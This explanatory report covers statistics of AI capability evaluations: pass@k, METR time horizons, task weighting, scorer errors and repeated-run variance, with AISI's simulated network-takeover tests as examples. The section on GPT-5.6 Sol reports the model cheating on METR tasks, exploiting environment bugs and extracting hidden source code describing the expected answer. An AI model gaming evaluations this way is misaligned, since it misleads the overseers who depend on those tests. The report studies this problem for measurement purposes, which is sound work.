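Individual challenges don't test whether an agent can carry out a long attack, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defended the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

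Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) both report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and doesn't explain the change. It also reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

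NIST, the US standards agency, later reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished the same network in 1 of 10 attempts with the same token limit. The table compares these results with that of Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April tests, which never finished. The 95% intervals are exact and two-sided, and assume independent attempts.

| Model | Attempts that finished | Interval for the success rate | Estimated pass@10 | Interval for pass@10 |
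|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% | 0% to 97.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 100% | 2.5% to 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (May figure) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 100% | 50% to above 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 100% | 50% to above 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 100% | 95% to above 99.9% |

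The last four rows have the same estimated pass@10, but some of the estimates are much more uncertain than others. Kimi K3's true pass@10 could be below 3%, while the newer Mythos checkpoint's is very likely above 95%. The dispute over whether GPT-5.5 finished two or three times doesn't change its estimated pass@10.

The success counts separate the models better, but ten attempts per model are too few to separate them well. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six of its ten attempts, and the older one finished three. If both had the same success rate, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 37% that nine successes would be split at least this unevenly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this task.

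There is other evidence for an improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

The same test gives a probability of 21% for Opus 4.6's zero completions against the first Mythos checkpoint's three, and 6% for Kimi K3's one against the newer checkpoint's six. If two models had true success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need 40 to 50 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take more than 4 billion tokens per model.

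### What average steps completed adds

AISI also reports how many of the 32 steps each model completed on average. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. NIST reports averages of 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models, 17 for Kimi K3, and 11 for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model.

The average number of steps completed can separate models that have the same pass@10 score, because it counts progress made in failed attempts. It can also show that models with very different pass@10 scores performed similarly. Kimi K3's estimated pass@10 is 100% and Opus 4.6's is 0%, but their averages differ by only one step. One lucky run could account for the whole difference in pass@10. Two institutes ran these tests separately, so even the one-step difference may reflect how they set up the agents.

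A few completed attempts can raise the average a lot. Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps. The three completed attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only about two steps more than the average Opus 4.6 attempt, so most of the six-step difference between the models comes from the three completed attempts.

Steps also vary in difficulty. An average of 22 steps could mean that most attempts stop at the same hard step, or that they stop at many different ones. In the first case, one improvement might let the model finish nearly every time, while in the second it would have to improve at many things. AISI's chart helps a little by showing the minimum and maximum number of steps completed across attempts, but the number of attempts that stopped at each step would be more useful.

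Partial progress may also matter. An attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps hasn't taken over the network but may already have done damage, and a human could continue from there.

### Ten short attempts or one long one

An evaluator with 100 million tokens to spend on a task can run ten attempts of 10 million or one attempt of 100 million. Let F(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds before it has used t tokens. Ten independent attempts with b tokens each succeed at least once with probability

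1 − (1 − F(b))^10

and one attempt with the same total budget succeeds with probability F(10b). These are equal if the agent is equally likely to succeed with each additional token, regardless of what it has done so far. Starting again then costs nothing and gains nothing. Most tasks aren't like that.

Long attempts seem to do better on The Last Ones, for example. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, every model's estimated pass@10 would have been zero.

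Suppose instead that an agent chooses an approach at the start, has a 20% chance of choosing a good one and never reconsiders. With a good approach, it finishes within 10 million tokens. Ten short attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time, but one long attempt would succeed only 20% of the time, because extra tokens don't help an agent that stays with a bad approach.

Pass@10 measures how much an agent gains from fresh starts, while testing it with a bigger budget measures how much it gains from continuing, including by noticing and repairing mistakes. An attacker can combine the two, so neither number alone gives the best result the attacker could get for a given amount of money.

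Long attempts also let an evaluator estimate how an agent would do with a lower token limit. An evaluator who records when each of ten 100-million-token attempts succeeded can count how many did so within the first 10 million tokens, whereas ten attempts that stop at 10 million can't show what would have happened later. The count is only an approximation, because an agent that knows its limit may work differently when the limit is lower.

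### AISI's tests with larger budgets

AISI tested how much token limits affect performance by running models with low to very high limits on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. It measured overall success, reliability, efficiency and the hardest task each model could complete.

On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Around 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved results by about 22% on a benchmark of mathematics and academic questions. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check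 its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak.

Longer tasks also needed more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, the researchers found the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. That minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens.

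AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures seem to rise faster than the fitted relationship. The fit may underestimate how quickly the tokens needed rise with task length, because it leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its token limit. In either case, a fixed token limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first.

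The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Across models from the past year, the estimated rate of improvement was about 60% higher with the larger limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

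The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's narrow suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI reported then that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within that limit and the sixth every time without it. The average success rate on those six tasks was therefore as uninformative as pass@10, and evaluators needed harder tasks.

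### A harder network and 23 successful attempts

AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models finished it in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra attempt.

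Pass@10 distinguishes these models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither pass@10 nor pass@1 distinguishes them from each other. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. At that rate, an agent would succeed ten times in a row only about 5% of the time, so 12 of 12 doesn't establish a high pass^10.

The two models still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens. Under a 50-million-token limit, at least half of its successful attempts would have counted as failures unless the model had worked differently.

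In every attempt, including the 23 successes, a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise", and it plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately. The 23 successes therefore provide no direct evidence of how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point.

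The tests also ran with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.

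## METR's time horizon, the weighting of task families and the counting of cheating

AISI could distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra only by time and cost, because both models finished AISI's hardest network on every completed attempt. METR's time horizon avoids this kind of ceiling. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level. A model that already solves nearly every one-hour task can still improve its horizon by solving longer ones.

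*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The shortest are multiple-choice questions about things like file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a piece of financial software run about 30 times faster. For most tasks, the researchers timed skilled people and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They estimated the length of the rest. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

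The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours, which METR (2026) lists as a common misreading. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. With its terms rearranged, the model is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

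where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, which is why h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

### Five hours or 27 minutes

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Those two points determine the whole curve. At 27 minutes the success rate is 80%, so (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, which gives β = 0.585. For an eight-hour task, the model then predicts

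1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.585) = 43%

and for a one-hour task it predicts 71%. The curve is very flat. Making the task eight times as long costs the agent only 28 percentage points.

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 53 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The difference at 80% is small enough to be noise. Still, Opus 4.5 is a large improvement only for users who can accept an agent that fails half the time, not for those who need a dependable one.

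METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faults made 2% of tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% success at any length.

Someone worried about a single success would want the time horizon at a success rate well below 50%. A pass@10 of 50% needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt, and the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 drops to 6.7% at about 435 hours, or 11 working weeks. That figure is too unreliable to take seriously, because the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours and the curve has no data beyond that. The conversion from pass@10 to a per-attempt rate also assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent.

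Tasks of similar length clearly don't all have the same success rate. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its then-estimated time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, pass@10 would be 99.9%. With this split, it could be as low as 67% if the agent can't do any of the tasks it always failed. It may be able to do some of them, since METR now runs only six attempts per task, and an agent with a 5% success rate fails six times in a row 74% of the time.

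Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI systems in general and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

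### A family of one and a family of sixteen

METR gives tasks from large families less weight so that those families don't dominate the fit. Kwa and colleagues weight each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so the whole family has a weight of √n.

In a suite with one family of a single task and another of 16 tasks, the single task has a weight of 1 and each of the 16 has a weight of 1/4. The larger family has a total weight of 4, so it counts four times as much as the smaller one, rather than 16 times.

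Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts at the lone task and 20% of attempts at each of the others. Its pass@10 is 9.6% on the first and 89% on the rest. The average depends on the weighting:

| Weighting | Large family's share of the total weight | Average success rate | Average pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 94% | 19% | 85% |
| Inverse square root | 80% | 16% | 73% |
| Every family equal | 50% | 10.5% | 49% |

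With a cut-off of 50%, this agent would pass under two of the weightings and narrowly fail under the third. A result such as "14 of 20 task families" gives every family equal weight, whether it contains one task or 16.

The square root is a compromise, and Kwa and colleagues don't derive it from data. By Kish's design effect, 16 tasks count as four independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.2, and four tasks count as two if the correlation is 0.33. In general, the rule matches a correlation of 1/(1 + √n) for a family of n tasks, so it suits a suite whose larger families contain more varied tasks. The rule itself can't show whether METR's larger families do.

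Kwa and colleagues also tried weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally. The growth trend over time hardly changed, but this doesn't show that a single model's score would hardly change too. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the right weights depend on the question being asked. Equal task weights measure performance on a task drawn at random from the suite, while equal family weights measure performance on a task from a randomly drawn family. Their own statistical models predicted held-out results better than the baseline under all three weighting schemes.

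### The present suite and its ceiling

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the others have estimates.

The same models scored differently after METR changed its task suite. Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random noise. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

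The larger suite was soon too easy as well. METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that the chart still ended there.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from one set of attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent gets a better score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

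| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the first figure, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. By the third, it is far ahead of both. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

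Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent finishes the task by permitted means. This can understate what the agent can do, because an agent that cheats might have succeeded without cheating. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the task. Suppose an agent would succeed on 5% of honest attempts but cheats on half of all attempts. Its pass@10 is then 22%, compared with 40% if it never cheated.

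Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the agent would have done as well in them as in its honest attempts at the same task. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the easier ones. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate, because the agent cheated on them so often. This is why the interval is so wide.

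The third treatment credits the agent with a skill it may not have, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the agent could do the work without one. Finding the answer can itself take ability, which may be worth reporting separately in a cyber evaluation.

Cheating has only recently become a problem. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that models sometimes used forbidden methods on one machine-learning task, but judged that cheating didn't meaningfully affect their results.

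### One false pass in ten

The way an evaluator counts cheating affects pass@10 more than it affects the time horizon. Suppose an agent fails a task nine times and cheats once. If the evaluator counts the cheating attempt as a success instead of a failure, the agent's estimated success rate rises from 0% to 10%, while its estimated pass@10 rises from 0% to 100%. If the evaluator discards the attempt, only nine are left, and the estimator for pass@10 is undefined.

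Accidental scoring errors have the same effect. The earlier scorer that wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts gives an incapable agent a pass@10 of 18%. In a suite of 20 families like the invented one, with ten attempts at each hard variant, this agent would appear to solve the hard variant in 3.7 families on average. A strong agent's score would barely change. If its true success rate were 50%, the scorer would accept 51% of its attempts, and its pass@10 would be 99.9% with or without these errors.

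The damage is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where evaluators look for the first signs of a dangerous capability. If the true success rate is 1%, the same scorer accepts about 3% of attempts. That raises pass@10 from 9.6% to 26%. Two out of three accepted attempts are false, so somebody has to audit the successes.

The 18% figure assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent. If they all come from one faulty task in a suite of 50, which the scorer accepts every time, the average error is still 2%, but retries add no further false successes and the incapable agent's average pass@10 is also 2%. Cheating probably falls between these two cases. A loophole belongs to a particular task, but the agent may need several attempts to find it. If the agent finds the loophole on 5% of attempts, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one false success.

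Tasks with such faults are common enough to matter. When METR moved to its current suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of another 40. It says it generally made these changes because the tasks were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. They reran the benchmark's own scorers on the saved outputs and found mistakes in both directions, including recorded passes that scored zero the second time. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four of their checks. The other 65 were not necessarily false, because some checks can fail a genuine pass. One check requires the result to stay in the same score band over five runs, so a task that an agent solves once in five runs fails it, even though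 pass@k is meant to count such successes. A pass also fails if nobody can rerun the scorer offline.

### Failures that aren't the agent's fault

The opposite error is a failed attempt by an agent that could have succeeded. This can happen because a tool is broken, the instructions are cut off, or the evaluators put too little work into elicitation.

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on nearly any task, as when the agent refuses on ethical grounds or the software crashes. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

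Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first work on real failures, spurious failures and tradeoffs using a separate set of practice tasks. In the actual test, they leave real failures alone and correct spurious ones by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, repairing it partway through and letting the agent continue, or counting the attempt as a success. They can choose in advance whether to leave tradeoffs alone or correct them. METR described this approach as informed guesswork because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

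The third way of correcting a spurious failure, counting it as a success, is risky with pass@10 because a single crashed attempt counted this way raises the estimate for that task to 100%. Running the task again is safer, as long as the crash was unrelated to the agent's actions. If evaluators also replace three ordinary failures with fresh attempts, they are measuring pass@13. At a 5% success rate per attempt, that raises the chance of at least one success from 40% to 49%.

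Leaving random faults uncorrected does less harm. If 30% of attempts crash at random, an agent with a 10% success rate drops to 7%, and its pass@10 falls from 65% to 52%. But retries can't make up for a fault that affects every attempt, and weak elicitation is usually such a fault. An agent that misreads a tool's format will misread it on all ten attempts. If better prompts would raise its success rate from 2% to 10%, its pass@10 would rise from 18% to 65%. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of two models and made only minor adjustments for the others, so they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound.

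The guidelines also list very high variance between attempts at the same task as a warning sign, with scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 as METR's example. The cause could be an ambiguous instruction, an occasional crash or a task that a lucky guess can solve. Success on very hard tasks is another warning sign because it may also come from a lucky guess. A high pass@10 with a low success rate also reflects inconsistent results across attempts, so one success in ten needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a rare ability.

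Under the guidelines, evaluators should read every attempt that scored below the maximum. This would miss an agent that cheated to get full marks, although there is separate advice about memorized solutions. METR's current procedure covers both spurious failures and cheating. Evaluators choose an agent setup and fix spurious failures on practice tasks, then run the main suite and check whether the agent had enough tokens. Language models, keyword searches and people flag possible cheating, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

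The software that runs the evaluations can affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed its software, it tested five models on the same tasks with both versions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old version, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new one. METR suspects that the old version's prompts and tools happened to suit those two models better.

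## Coding and mathematics models run many times on the same tasks

Long attempts are expensive, so METR runs each agent only about six times on a task, and AISI ran its simulated network attack ten times per model. The best data on repeated attempts therefore come from coding and mathematics, where researchers have run agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and simpler models 10,000 times on the same problem.

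### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Most published scores for coding agents come from a single attempt at each task. To find out how much such a score depends on luck, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two agent programs, the minimal nano-agent and the richer R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, with one attempt at every issue per run.

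Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs was typically 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two identical agents run once each would score at least 2 points apart about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

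Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in any configuration, but it changed some scores. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%.

Results on individual issues varied much more than the total score. The table compares two of the agents with hypothetical agents that have the same success rate on every issue.

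| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Mixed results in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Same average, all issues equally hard | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% | 87% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Same average, all issues equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10% | 89% |

The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5. DeepSWE-preview solved more than a third of issues in some attempts but not others, yet its total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because lucky and unlucky attempts mostly cancel out over 500 issues. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is dependable on any one task.

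Retries helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where its score rose from 35.4% with one attempt to 60.3% with five. In nano-agent, the same model at the same temperature solved 63.8% of issues with one attempt. Switching to the better agent program raised the score slightly more than four extra attempts did, so a high pass@5 can partly reflect retries making up for weak elicitation.

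### How a small difference grows

Two attempts at the same task usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first differing token appeared at a median position of 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0.

A language model calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it, so one different word slightly changes the probabilities of everything that follows. At first only the wording differs. Once a tool call differs, the environment returns different output, and the agent plans its next step from different information. In the Django example, the two attempts' first searches returned different code.

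Early divergence doesn't explain which attempts fail, though. Nearly all pairs of attempts diverge early, but Devstral-2 solved almost half the issues on all five attempts. Many different routes lead to a correct patch on an easy issue. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where the texts first differ, not the point after which an attempt could no longer succeed.

They expect results to vary more on longer tasks because a difference has more steps in which to grow. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it, and a longer attempt also gives an agent more chances to notice and repair a mistake.

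### Unreliable agents and unclear instructions

The gap is even wider for agents that operate a desktop computer. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks and never solved the remaining 22%.

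The researchers then tried to remove the causes of this inconsistency one at a time. They set the temperature to 0 and used software that keeps request batching from affecting the output. With no randomness left, each task would either always succeed or always fail, so the average success rate would equal pass^3. UI-TARS-1.5 had a success rate of 29.0% and a pass^3 of 20.5%, so some variation remained, presumably from the computer environment. Two of the three models became more reliable with these settings, but the third became less reliable.

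Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the scorer would check, the GPT-5 agent's success rate on one attempt rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and its pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the earlier failures probably came from reasonable readings of the task that the scorer didn't accept. The new instructions may also have made some tasks easier, since the researchers used the scorer's code to write them, although they tried to leave out details that would make a task trivial.

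If an instruction has two reasonable meanings and the agent picks one at random, ten attempts will almost certainly include the intended one, so part of the gain from retries in pass@10 comes from guessing what the evaluator wanted. In the same experiments, the GPT-5 agent did better with one attempt at a clarified task (68.1%) than with up to five retries after being told only that it had failed (64.5%). Kimi 2.5 did better with the retries (62.3%) than with the clarified task (55.5%).

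### What ten attempts say about a hundred

An evaluator may stop after ten attempts, but someone misusing a model might make hundreds. As Singh and Singh proved, ten attempts per task generally don't determine pass@100, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The reason is easiest to see by writing pass@k in terms of pass^k. For two attempts,

pass@2 = 2 × pass^1 − pass^2

and in general

pass@k = C(k, 1) × pass^1 − C(k, 2) × pass^2 + C(k, 3) × pass^3 − …

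with the last term containing pass^k. Ten attempts per task allow an evaluator to estimate pass^1 through pass^10. Pass@100 also depends on pass^11 through pass^100, and those require longer series of attempts. Adding tasks makes the first ten values more precise without revealing any of the other ninety.

Two pools of tasks can give the same results at two attempts per task but very different results at 100. Suppose success rates in one large pool are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while in another, half the tasks have a rate of 21.13% and half 78.87%. If an agent attempts every task twice, both pools give a third of tasks with no successes, a third with one and a third with two. After 100 attempts per task, about 1% of the first pool remains unsolved, compared with about one task in 40 billion in the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts per task.

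One exception is an agent that solves each task in a very large pool either in all ten attempts or in none. Its success rates must all be 0 or 100%, so more attempts would change nothing. The theorem also assumes that the tasks are drawn from a larger pool. On a fixed list, repeated attempts gradually reveal each task's own success rate, but ten attempts leave most of those rates very uncertain.

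Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that needs only the share of tasks still unsolved. If that share is u after n attempts, then after k attempts it lies between

u^(k/n) and u

If exactly 40% of tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts, the share unsolved after 100 attempts is between 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, and 40%. Pass@100 can therefore be anywhere from 60% to about 99.99%.

Pass@10 is 60% for an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. It is also 60% for an agent that solves each task in 8.8% of attempts. Pass@100 is still 60% for the first agent but 99.99% for the second. For the second agent, each task has a 40% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts and almost no chance after a hundred.

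The full counts would easily distinguish these extremes, because in one case the agent would succeed on either all ten attempts or none at each task, and in the other it would usually succeed no more than once or twice. Reporting the counts narrows the range a lot. Ten attempts per task still give a poor estimate of how many tasks have success rates of around 1% to 10%. At a 1% success rate, an agent has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts but a 63% chance of solving the task at least once in a hundred.

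For the invented agent with 20 task families, the exact rates give an average pass@10 of 58% and a pass@100 of 79%. The pass@10 average alone would be consistent with a pass@100 anywhere from 58% to 99.98%.

The unsolved share is also an estimate. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 30% to 50%. This widens the range for pass@100 to between 50% and more than 99.99%.

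### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Checking how pass@k grows requires data with very large k. For *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues generated 10,000 answers per problem on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a pass@100 of 82.9% and a pass@10,000 of 98.44%, solving all but two problems at least once.

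Even Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, solved 57% of MATH problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, up from 0.27% with one. The scorer checked only the final answer, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues also ran a coding agent up to 250 times per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues. Using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, the agent solved 15.9% of issues on one attempt and 56% within 250. If all the issues had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

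Retrying a weaker model could also cost less than running a stronger one once. With the same agent program, five attempts with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Someone with a cheap model and a reliable way to check its work may therefore do better than single-attempt scores suggest.

Singh and Singh used the 10,000-answer data to estimate how much a smaller evaluation would miss. They assumed unlimited tasks with the same spread of success rates as the observed ones, then calculated every value of pass@1,000 that would fit the resulting counts. The table shows the ranges for 16 and 64 attempts per task. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

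| Problems and Llama-3 model | Pass@16 | Pass@1,000 in the full data | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 66.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, 70B | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92% to above 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 15.8% | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

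Singh and Singh express the uncertainty as the ratio of the highest possible failure rate to the lowest. With 16 attempts, this ratio ranges from 1.5 for CodeContests to over 2,600 for the 70B model on MATH. In percentage points of pass@1,000, however, CodeContests has the widest range (27 points), and the 70B model on MATH has a range of about 8. For a dangerous capability, the difference between solving 22.5% and 49.7% of tasks would usually matter more than the difference between failing on 8% and failing on almost none.

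The very narrow ranges at 64 attempts assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would take a huge number of tasks, so they don't show that 64 attempts are enough for an ordinary benchmark. When Singh and Singh simulated 128 randomly drawn tasks with 16 attempts each, using the success rates of the 8B model on MATH, the typical 95% interval for pass@1,000 from their simple bound ran from 58% to nearly 100%. An interval based on the full counts should be narrower, but they didn't calculate one.

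The width also depends on the tasks. In the GSM8K data, one problem has a success rate of 0.13% and every other problem is above 20%. That isolated hard problem is easy to account for, whereas a gradual spread of hard problems, as in MATH, can be explained in more ways.

### Forecasts that assume a shape

An evaluator who is willing to assume how success rates are spread can replace the range with a single forecast. Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often described the growth of pass@k well:

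pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

with a and b both negative. The fit was poor in some cases, including one with formal mathematical proofs.

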